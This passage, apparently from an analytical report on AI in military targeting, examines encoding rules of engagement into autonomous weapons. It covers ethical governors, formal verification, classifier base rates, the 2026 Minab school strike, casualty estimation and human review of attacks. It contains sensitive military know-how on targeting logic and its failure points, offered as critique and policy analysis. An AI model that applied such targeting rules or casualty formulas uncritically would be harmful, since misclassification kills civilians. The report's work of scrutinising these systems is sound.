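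A rule that applies only when a positive statement is present also fails silently. If the map omits the cemetery, the statement about a landmark never appears, the prohibition does not apply and the attack goes ahead. The team made a larger assumption of the same kind, that sensors will eventually distinguish combatants from civilians accurately and report a level of certainty. If they cannot, the governor will act on false information even though its rules are correct.

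The project went no further than a demonstration. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office had funded it with $300,000 over three years. Arkin said that researchers who hand in such work get "little or no feedback", and the magazine found no sign that the Pentagon planned to use it. Arkin and his colleagues called the work a proof of concept and said its constraints would not necessarily capture everything a battlefield requires.

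### Checking the orders before the mission

The governor checks one action at a time, in the field, while researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California try to check a whole mission before launch. They write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format that people can read and software can translate into running code. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes each mission as a flow chart of goals, each with three exits. For example, a drone boat may have to inspect a ship. If it succeeds, it moves on to the next goal. If its camera fails permanently, it takes the failure exit and goes home. If it detects that continuing would break a rule, it takes the third exit, which might lead to a call to a human commander.

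Software can easily confirm that such orders follow the right format, but *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues) found that check insufficient, so it added an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines vehicles, goals and constraints and the relations between them. The ontology records whether a vehicle can carry out a particular goal and whether it can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. From these entries, reasoning software can prove that the vehicles are capable of the mission and that no path through the flow chart leads one of them to break a constraint. It can also show that at least one path might succeed.

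These proofs are reliable only if the entries are correct. If a planner records that the boat can recognise a fishing vessel, the software treats this as true. The ontology does not define what a constraint means or which signs show that a breach is near, and Brutzman and colleagues leave engineers to supply both separately.

The team also had trouble with the logic of OWL, the web standard they used. OWL treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires every strike to have an approving officer and the orders name none, OWL may infer that some unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. It also allows two names to refer to one thing, so if a rule permits one armed drone and the orders list two, it may treat them as the same drone. Both behaviors make sense for describing web pages, where information is never complete, but they are dangerous in a weapons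 check. The team has been exploring a different standard to avoid them.

Earlier versions of the school's control methods guided two underwater vehicles in sea trials. Brutzman wrote in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that the ontology had been demonstrated in tests and simulation, but that field experiments were still in preparation.

Another method, model checking, explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a given property holds in all of them. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied it to an agent for an uncrewed aircraft. A planner gives the agent several plans and notes which principles each would violate, and the agent ranks the plans. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the check confirmed that the agent chose a plan violating a principle only when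 every other available plan was worse.

In the test cases, an aircraft making an emergency landing might have an empty field, a field crossed by power lines or a public road available. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that the check covered every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a road only when it had no empty field. Three options that may each be present or absent give eight combinations, which a person could check by hand. The method becomes valuable when a mission has 20 such conditions, which give more than a million combinations.

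Model checkers can now examine the code an agent will actually run, and they do this in advance, so the check does not slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a 2026 paper on robots for dangerous sites, gives the example of proving that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. For a weapon, a checker could prove that the agent never fires while it believes the target is outside the zone, but not that the target is where the agent believes it to be.

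In a related criticism, Nallur (2020) argues in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that the method assumes the designers foresaw the agent's operating context, which is unrealistic in open and changing surroundings. A battlefield is an extreme case because the enemy deliberately tries to create situations the designers did not foresee.

### Checking actions during the mission

The most recent proposal returns to checking each action as it happens. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal interlock", software attached to an AI agent that tests its actions against machine-readable legal documents. Most of their proposal concerns business, but they extend it to armed forces. A military planner would write a mission plan in the usual format for orders and add rules beside the relevant paragraphs. Each rule would state a condition, what the system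 may or may not do, and whom it must notify.

The interlock can allow an action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to another control system that has the authority to decide. A machine-learning component may make the result stricter but can never turn a denial into permission. The imaginary drone's radio link likewise accepted only commands that tightened the limits. Planners could also require several officers' interlocks to allow an attack before the weapon can fire.

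The proposal's example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A chip inside the drone checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan, even after the drone loses radio contact, and the drone's authority to continue expires at limits the plan sets in advance. For weapons, Blycha and colleagues would let the interlock deny an attack outside the plan but leave judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and a legal officer. This is more modest than Arkin's design, which tried to calculate proportionality.

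Little of this has been tested yet. Blycha and colleagues have left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they are still waiting for results from a simulation of the general system. The closest evidence they cite comes from Flinders University researchers, who placed a layer of fixed rules around language models that advise government staff. The layer improved the performance of all four models across about 12,600 scored answers. But the researchers limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded agents that act, so the result only weakly supports putting such a layer on a weapon.

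Other researchers leave the ROE in English and use a language model to apply them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten ROE for guarding a checkpoint. Software retrieves the relevant rules for the model, and a second model evaluates the first one's decision. Nobody has to translate the rules, but the same questions about what they mean then arise inside the model, where they are harder to inspect. One rule forbids force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, but no sensor measures intent. Another requires defensive monitoring whenever intent is ambiguous, so the result depends on what the model classifies as ambiguous.

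### One rule from English into logic

A single short rule is enough to show where the difficulties lie: "Do not fire outside the zone except in self-defence against a hostile act." Let F mean that the system fires, Z that the target is in the zone, and S that firing would be self-defence against a hostile act. The rule then becomes:

F → (Z ∨ S)

The system may fire only if the target is in the zone (Z) or the shot is self-defence (S). The governor would store this rule as a prohibition on firing when "NOT Z AND NOT S" is true.

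The formula only forbids firing outside the zone, so a target inside it still has to pass every other rule. People often take "not outside the zone" to mean "anything inside the zone", and a programmer who makes that mistake will write code that permits every shot inside the zone.

S also combines several claims that the software has to establish separately:

| Part of the rule | What the software must establish | Possible evidence | How it could go wrong |
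|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the zone | Where the shot will land and how far its effects will reach | A map, satellite navigation and the measured range to the target | Jamming shifts the system's estimate of its own position, or a target just inside the line puts houses beyond it within the blast. |
| A hostile act | Somebody has used force against people or property that the ROE protect | Microphones, cameras that detect muzzle flashes, radar that tracks shells, and reports from troops | A firework or a hunter's shot resembles an attack. |
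| By this target | The person or vehicle in the sights carried out the act | A flash or a shell's path traced back to its origin | The gunman has left, and a farmer is standing in the same place. |
| Self-defence | The attack is still under way or about to resume, and force is necessary to stop it | Continuous observation of the attacker and of the troops under attack | The attacker has stopped in order to surrender, and the sensors register only a pause. |

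The logic must also handle missing evidence. If satellite navigation fails, the system cannot determine whether Z is true. A programmer who writes the prohibition as "TargetOutsideZone AND NOT S" repeats the cemetery mistake, because without a position the software never produces "TargetOutsideZone" and the prohibition never applies. Using "NOT Z" in place of "TargetOutsideZone" is safer if the software treats everything it cannot confirm as false, because it then forbids the shot unless it can confirm that the target is inside the zone or that self-defence is necessary.

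A commander can also use the exception to get around the rule. If "self" includes the drone, a commander who wants to destroy an artillery battery outside the zone can fly the drone over it until the crew opens fire. That is a hostile act, so the zone limit no longer protects the crew. Arkin and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by not letting the robot fire to defend itself, since a machine can be sacrificed, but they would still let it defend soldiers. A commander could therefore send a patrol to draw fire instead.

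The exception also needs a time limit. In a long war most enemy units have fired at somebody, so an exception without one would cover nearly all of them. The ROE could require that the target be attacking friendly troops at that moment, but mortar crews often pause between salvos, and a drone that followed this wording exactly would have to wait for more shells to land on the troops it was protecting. A limit of, say, five minutes since the last shot would work better, although somebody would have to choose the number and defend it after a mistake.

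A second exception makes even a rule's grammar uncertain. One common translation turns "hold fire unless attacked" into "hold fire OR attacked", but *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that this causes trouble when a rule contains more than one "unless". An order might read "Hold fire unless the unit is under attack, unless the colonel approves." With p for holding fire, q for an attack and r for approval, one programmer could write p ∨ q ∨ r, which lets the unit fire if either exception is true. Another could write (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which lets it fire only if both are true. Sometimes the second "unless" cancels the first exception instead. In the paper's example, a care robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway.

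Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the ROE oblige the system to defend troops under attack and prohibit it from damaging hospitals. Gunmen outside the zone then attack a patrol from beside a hospital, and the only available weapon would damage the building. The exception to the zone rule applies, so that rule doesn't prevent the system from firing, but one of the other two rules requires it to fire and the other forbids it. Arkin's governor tests prohibitions first, so it would hold fire, and the patrol would get no help from the drone.

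*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to prevent such deadlocks in software. Programmers write the conditions for each branch of a rule so that only one branch can apply in any situation. A model checker can find the combinations that nobody has resolved. People still have to decide whether the hospital or the patrol should come first. A commander would normally make that choice with a lawyer's advice when the case arose, but with coded ROE, somebody has to make it in advance for every hospital and patrol.

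### Whether the law can be coded at all

Each repair to the zone rule added words that need interpreting. Lawyers call such words open-textured, because their meaning is clear in typical cases but unclear in borderline ones. Firing a rifle at soldiers is plainly a hostile act. Jamming a drone's navigation so that it crashes might be one, and shining a bright light at its camera probably is not, but the definition does not settle either case.

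The problem also arises with self-driving cars. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to turn parts of the UK Highway Code into rules for them. One rule tells drivers to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". Human drivers know what this means, but software may need additional common-sense rules to apply it. A car can at least measure the speeds and distances that a safe gap depends on, whereas there is no unit for measuring "excessive" civilian harm.

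No one can list all the exceptions either. Suppose wedding guests fire rifles into the air as a drone passes over a patrol. The drone's sensors detect gunfire close to the troops, and every condition of the self-defence test may appear to be met. Programmers could add an exception for weddings, but people also fire into the air at funerals and after football matches. A soldier with no rule about weddings might still understand the scene from the music and the dancing children. Nallur identifies this as a basic weakness of rules fixed in advance, and adds that even simple contradictions between rules make it hard to guarantee how a system will behave.

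Nallur also claims that no known ethical governor could infer whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's table does produce an answer, but only because people have already made the judgement by choosing the necessity number and deciding how much damage each level permits. The software looks up their decision and applies it to a situation they never saw.

Arkin replies to the general objection in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* by comparing machines with human soldiers. He accepts that no machine will behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that machines can do better than soldiers. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its own life. It has no anger or fear, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person could follow. To show how badly soldiers can behave, he cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10%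 of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

The standard is reasonable. If a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers would have killed in the same circumstances, its mistakes would be a poor argument for sending the soldiers. But Arkin's survey covered only how people behaved, and nobody had measured a governor in the same situations. Much of the misconduct was also something an armed drone could hardly commit, such as kicking a civilian. The errors that matter most for a drone are attacks on the wrong people, which the figures above do not count. Arkin lists both recognizing combatants accurately and translating law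 into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems remaining".

A mistranslated rule also affects every drone that carries it, perhaps on the same night, whereas soldiers misread a rule in different ways and one of them may object. In the survey, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. A soldier who is unsure can call an officer, but a governor without a rule for weddings cannot detect that one is missing and will return a result as usual.

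The finding about modified ROE is the strongest argument for coded rules, since a tired unit cannot set aside a prohibition that a governor enforces. But two-key permission covers only the law in long-term memory, not the ROE in short-term memory, which planners refill for each mission.

The seriousness of the open-texture objection depends on what the coded rules are for. If they authorise attacks, as the obligations in Arkin's governor do, a missing exception can kill people, and the claim that machines will do better needs evidence that does not yet exist. If they can only block attacks that a person has separately decided on, a missing prohibition leaves civilians no less protected than they would be without the rules, as long as the person does not become less careful because a checker is running. This favours coding the rules whose terms a machine can measure, such as zones, time limits,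 lists of protected sites and permitted weapons, and leaving judgements about hostile intent and proportionality to people.

A blocking rule can also be wrong, and in the hospital example the patrol bears the consequences. A force that wants its troops to accept such a system will have to tell them beforehand which shots the system will not take on their behalf.

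## Recognising civilians and setting a limit on harm to them

A commander deciding whether to attack relies on a judgement about who or what the target is and an estimate of how many civilians the attack would kill. Software increasingly supplies both. Coded rules such as those in Arkin's governor depend on the same two inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

A classifier is a program that sorts what a sensor detects into classes such as "fighter" and "civilian". It usually gives each person a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the people who set up the system choose a threshold above which it flags someone as a fighter. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 normally spares more civilians, but the classifier also misses more fighters, some of whom may later attack the system's own side.

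A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the person is a fighter only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 90% of the people who score 0.9 are fighters. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with cases where they know whether the person is a fighter, but the correction may fail in conditions that differ from those cases.

In a 2021 case, the US Air Force trained an experimental program to find a single missile seen at an angle, then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was confident of being right 90% of the time. A rule requiring 80% certainty would probably have stopped few of its mistakes.

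### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

A classifier that identifies fighters as accurately in the field as it did in testing can still flag more civilians than fighters. In a town of 9,800 civilians and 200 fighters, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both groups would correctly flag 190 fighters, but it would also flag 5% of the civilians, or 490 people. Civilians would make up 72% of the 680 people flagged.

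The reason is that civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the fighters. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = (fighters ÷ civilians) × (share of fighters flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged)

For this town, the odds that a person classified as a fighter really is one are 200/9,800 × 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 49, which is a 28% chance. The table compares this result with those for a second classifier in the same town and for the first classifier at a front line where 9,000 of the 10,000 people are fighters.

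| Place and classifier | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town; right about 95% of both groups | 190 | 490 | 72% | 10 |
| Town; right about 99.5% of civilians and 80% of fighters | 160 | 49 | 23% | 40 |
| Front line; right about 95% of both groups | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% | 450 |

The second classifier finds fewer fighters, but its list is much more reliable. Even so, nearly one in four of the 209 people on it is a civilian. To reduce that share to one in 20 while still finding 160 fighters, the classifier would have to flag no more than about eight of the town's 9,800 civilians.

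To judge how far to trust a flag, a commander therefore needs both the manufacturer's accuracy figure and a rough idea of what proportion of the people in the area are fighters. In a town, nobody may know that proportion. Calibration also depends on it. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, 95% of the first classifier's flags would be correct. If engineers set its scores on that basis, it would give a score of about 0.95 to people who, in the town, have a 28% chance of being fighters.

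Checking each flag with a second sensor can greatly reduce the share of civilians among the people flagged. If another, equally accurate classifier examined the 680 flagged people, it would flag about 181 of the fighters and 25 of the civilians, and the share of civilians would fall to 12%. This works only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. A man with a length of pipe on his shoulder, for example, may look armed to both cameras. The same condition applies when AI compares data from several platforms, as the Pentagon expects in its revised doctrine, because two databases that copied the same old record provide only one piece of evidence.

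### What the law requires when there is doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires that a person be considered a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, places of worship and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

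Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule for persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment and does not override commanders' duty to protect their troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained this presumption. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

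A designer can build part of the presumption into software. A classifier with only two classes must label everyone a fighter or a civilian, even a figure half hidden by smoke. The designer can bring the program closer to the law by adding a third class, "unknown", and making every later rule treat it as "civilian". The designer must also decide what a "fighter" result permits. In the town, a person flagged by the first classifier is still more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the flag could justify a closer look but not an attack.

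The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt has no effect if nobody doubts that a target is military. For example, a database entry may read "naval headquarters" without showing that it was last checked ten years ago.

### Surrender, wounds and taking part in the fighting

Correctly recognising an enemy soldier is not enough to make an attack lawful, because Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

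People surrender in many ways, such as raising their hands, waving a shirt, laying down a rifle or walking slowly towards the enemy. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian dron​e that he wanted to give himself up. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. They understood his gestures because they were watching him through the camera and knew what a frightened man might be trying to tell them. A classifier trained to find soldiers might have correctly identified him as a soldier without detecting that he was surrendering.

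Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise. A man lying motionless in a field may be unconscious, asleep, dead or aiming a rifle, and a heat sensor could show a warm body in all four cases, because a corpse stays warm for some time. Even a visible wound does not prove that a soldier is protected, since a wounded soldier who is still shooting remains a lawful target. Medics may lawfully carry light weapons for self-defence, so software that searches for weapons can mistake them for fighters.

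Civilians present the opposite problem, because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. ICRC guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A farmer burying a bomb under a road meets this test and one burying an irrigation pipe does not, but the two can look the same from the air at dusk. A camera may show what is being buried if it is close enough, but it can't show what the farmer intends.

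The farmer's legal status also changes over time. Under the ICRC's guidance, he is a lawful target while planting the bomb and while travelling to and from the place, then regains protection at home, unless he has a continuous fighting role in an armed group. The United States and some other states consider this too generous to people who fight repeatedly. A programmer would have to choose one of these readings, and under either, the software would need information about the farmer's past actions.

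### How recognition gets worse in the field

Tests are often run in better conditions than a war provides, so a single accuracy figure from good weather can be misleading. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps on identifying tanks. Its soldiers were right 84% of the time and the Maven software about 60%, but Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The software has changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its present accuracy.

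A change of time and place can have a similar effect, even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. The research benchmark WILDS, released in 2021, includes a test in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building and land use, among them schools and military facilities. A model trained on images taken before 2013 was right about 60% of the time on new images from that period. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 53% overall and 32% in the region where it did worst.

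An enemy will try to fool the system with decoys and disguises. These also work on people, but a machine may fail on ones that would not fool a person, because it has learned the usual appearance of a soldier or a vehicle and has no wider understanding of the scene. In one American trial that the defence analyst Paul Scharre described in 2023, Marines approached a camera undetected by using crude disguises and ways of moving that were missing from the system's training data. False alarms endanger civilians more than missed targets do, because a decoy parked between houses can draw a missile onto the people who live there.

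Stale data is different, because every sensor can work properly and the weapon can hit exactly where its crew aimed it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

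Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent. The prosecutor in Minab later gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that only sources linked to the government had confirmed any figure. She also said the school served the families of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. Even if she was right, officers' children are civilians, and the Protocol does not release an attacker from its duties when the enemy uses human shields.

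The building had once been part of a Guards compound. Just Security reports that it became physically separate between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Satellite images showed the bright walls and play markings by 2018, but the targeting data did not change. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American inquiry had found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

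Several people or systems had information that could have stopped the strike. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks the Pentagon why it ignored the analyst's concerns and what procedure it has for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Those warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

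The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by drawing on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. By the time of the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

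#### Whether AI had a part

People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described a limited role for AI. The site, still classified as a Guards facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the list preparation that took hours in earlier conflicts. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

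These accounts best support the conclusion that software sped up the work while some of its users assumed it was making a check that nobody had asked it to make. Even this rests on unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. The military's records already listed the school as a base, and the accounts do not show that AI made that mistake. They also do not show that image-recognition software examined the building or that any program approved the strike. Anthropic's models were in use in the Iran operations too, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, but that alone is not evidence that a language model was involved with this target.

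Better software might have helped. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. However, if CNN's sources are right, officials set aside warnings before the strike, and on a busy night they could set aside a new flag too. A requirement like the 30-day limit on unchecked records would be a stronger safeguard if it blocked the target until somebody had looked at a recent image and signed for it. This would shorten the target list on the first day of a war, when commanders are least willing to accept a shorter one.

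#### The legal findings and the unpublished report

Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

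The Pentagon's own report remains unpublished, although officials said in September that it had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. On 9 November the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete.

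Egypt Independent reported that by early July the Pentagon had also not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and final phase of its damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. That phase might have helped reveal other errors in the same database.

### Estimating civilian deaths before a strike

An estimate of civilian casualties would probably not have saved the school. Planners count the civilians near a military target, and sometimes those inside a building they share with soldiers. If their records describe a building as part of a naval base, planners normally treat the people inside as military. A classification error can therefore reduce the estimated number of civilian deaths from more than a hundred to almost none.

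For targets that planners have classified correctly, the American method of collateral damage estimation works through five levels. It stops at the first level where the expected harm is low:

1. Planners confirm that the target is lawful and look for civilian objects within reach of the weapon's effects.
2. If there are any, planners consider types of weapon with a smaller reach, such as guided bombs.
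3. They compare particular combinations of warhead and fuse.
4. They adjust the attack, for example by setting the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground, or by using a solid building as a shield.
5. If civilian objects are still within reach, planners estimate how many people would die or suffer serious injury.

The last step combines the size of the affected area with tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night. In an invented example, a block of flats beside the target has 1,000 square metres of floor. The table gives three people per 100 square metres by day and six at night, so planners expect 30 people inside by day and 60 at night. The blast would reach 40% of the floor area and kill half the people there, so the estimate is six deaths by day and 12 at night. If a delayed fuse cut the affected area to 15%, the night estimate would fall to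 between four and five.

AI could improve several of these inputs. Software could count people in recent video of the street or detect washing on the balconies of a building marked as offices. But the estimate would still leave out a lot. The American method does not account for weapons that malfunction or predict who might be walking past. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target, unless planners know enough to expect them.

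The result is also an average, so an estimate of six deaths could describe an attack that kills about six people every time, or one that usually kills nobody but has a 10% chance of killing 60. A commander might treat these very differently, so software that reports only the average leaves out information the commander needs.

### Casualty cut-offs

Armed forces have used estimates of civilian deaths to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike. If planners expect more deaths than a set limit, usually called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, they must send the proposal to a higher commander.

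During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. Later limits have ranged from zero in some areas during the campaign against the Islamic State group to the 15 or 20 civilian deaths that Israeli officers said were allowed for each junior fighter marked by the Lavender targeting system.

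A cut-off determines which commander decides on a strike, but that commander may still approve only lawful strikes. If the limit is ten civilian deaths, a junior commander may consider a strike that would kill four civilians to destroy one empty lorry, but the harm would very likely be excessive and the attack unlawful. A strike that would kill 15 civilians but stop a missile aimed at a crowded city goes to a general, who might lawfully approve it. Political leaders can quickly raise the limit to 30, but this would not change whether either attack is lawful.

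Software can easily confuse a rule about who must approve a strike with permission to carry it out. A programmer who writes "if expected deaths are below ten, permit" has made that mistake, and the system will allow strikes expected to kill up to nine people. Arkin's table has a similar weakness, since it sets the permitted damage directly from the target's importance. The safer code is "if expected deaths are ten or more, send to the general; otherwise, send to the colonel". Either officer must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. The Straits Times reported that, under the Pentagon's revised doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use, which supports leaving that judgment to the officers.

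A limit on expected deaths per strike also does not restrict the total. If a force carried out 1,000 strikes in a day and expected each to kill two civilians, it would expect 2,000 civilian deaths, yet no strike would have been referred to a senior officer because of its expected casualties. Planners used to work slowly enough that commanders might notice such a total building up. As software helps planners produce targets faster, a second limit on total expected deaths becomes more useful, and a computer can easily keep that count.

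### Whether lives and military advantage can be compared

Many lawyers and philosophers object that the proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, although the two share no scale. Destroying a bridge might delay an enemy brigade by two days, and there is no agreed number of civilian deaths that equals that delay. Any formula must contain an exchange rate between harm and advantage, and whoever writes the software has to invent it. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal acknowledged part of the problem. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to give harm and advantage the same relative values.

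The usual reply is that commanders already make these comparisons, and have to. People often compare things without a common unit, as when a hospital chooses between a new scanner and two more nurses. The legal test is only whether the harm is excessive, and that can be obvious even without a common unit. For example, flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper would be excessive, but breaking a window to destroy a missile launcher would be acceptable.

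This reply shows that the comparison is possible in clear cases, but not that commanders make it consistently in hard ones. Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, gave hypothetical attacks to military officers and to experts in law and ethics, and found that their judgements varied widely. Automating the comparison with a fixed formula would treat similar cases alike, but a formula with a bad exchange rate would be consistently wrong, and because experts disagree, there is no accepted set of answers to test it against.

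Some choices between attacks don't require an exchange rate between military gain and civilian lives. If two attacks would achieve the same military result, the duty of precautions already requires commanders to prefer the one that would kill fewer civilians, where feasible. Software can search for less harmful options, as Arkin's governor did. In the example of the flats, it could propose the delayed fuse, or waiting until morning. A commander should then have to decide whether the best available attack is worth its expected civilian deaths, after seeing both the estimate and its uncertainty.

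## Keeping a person in the decision to attack

Armed forces usually promise that a person will make the decision to attack. The value of the promise depends on when that person acts, what they know at that moment and what the weapon does if they do nothing.

### Approving, supervising or setting limits

In a human-in-the-loop system, an operator must approve each proposed target before the weapon attacks. Just Security roughly equates this arrangement with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. If the operator is busy or the enemy jams the radio, the weapon does not attack.

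A supervised weapon attacks unless the person overseeing it, who is "on the loop", stops it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended ships since 1980, can work this way. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats approach than anyone could track. The supervisor may then have only seconds to intervene. If a ship detects an object 6 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second, and the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres, the operator has about 13 seconds to realise that the object is a friendly jet. Patriot crews failed to prevent this kind of mistake in 2003, when their missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

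A person can also set the limits beforehand and let the weapon act within them, as with the imaginary radar-hunting drone. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile for use when the enemy jams all communications. A commander authorises force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for a target using image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz sees little new in this, because people already launch radar-guided missiles in the same way and the main difference is a more capable seeker.

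### What a reviewer needs

Approving each attack, apparently the strictest of these arrangements, protects nobody if the reviewer agrees to everything. Suppose that software proposes attacking a house it has identified as a weapons store. The reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence, and information that did not come through the software. If the screen shows only the two intercepted calls behind the proposal, the reviewer can check whether the software interpreted them sensibly, but not whether a family lives in the house, which a recent photograph might show.

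The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, so that the attack stops unless a more senior officer overrules them and signs for it. An analyst who can only record a concern has much less power, as the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school found. Finally, the reviewer must not suffer for refusing. If a commander ranks staff by how many targets they approve per shift, careful reviewers will look slow.

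A force can partly test whether these conditions hold by counting refusals. If earlier checks found that one proposal in ten was wrong, 500 proposals should contain about 50 mistakes. Reviewers who refused only one of the 500 must have missed almost all of them.

### The time budget

Reviewing 100 proposed targets a day takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each and about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. The table assumes that one reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift.

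| Targets a day | Time per target | Total review time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 6 |
| 250 | 20 minutes | 83 hours | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 hours | 56 |

Real campaigns have reached the larger numbers. In mid-December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel's air force had hit more than 3,500 sites since a truce collapsed on 1 December, or about 250 a day. The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

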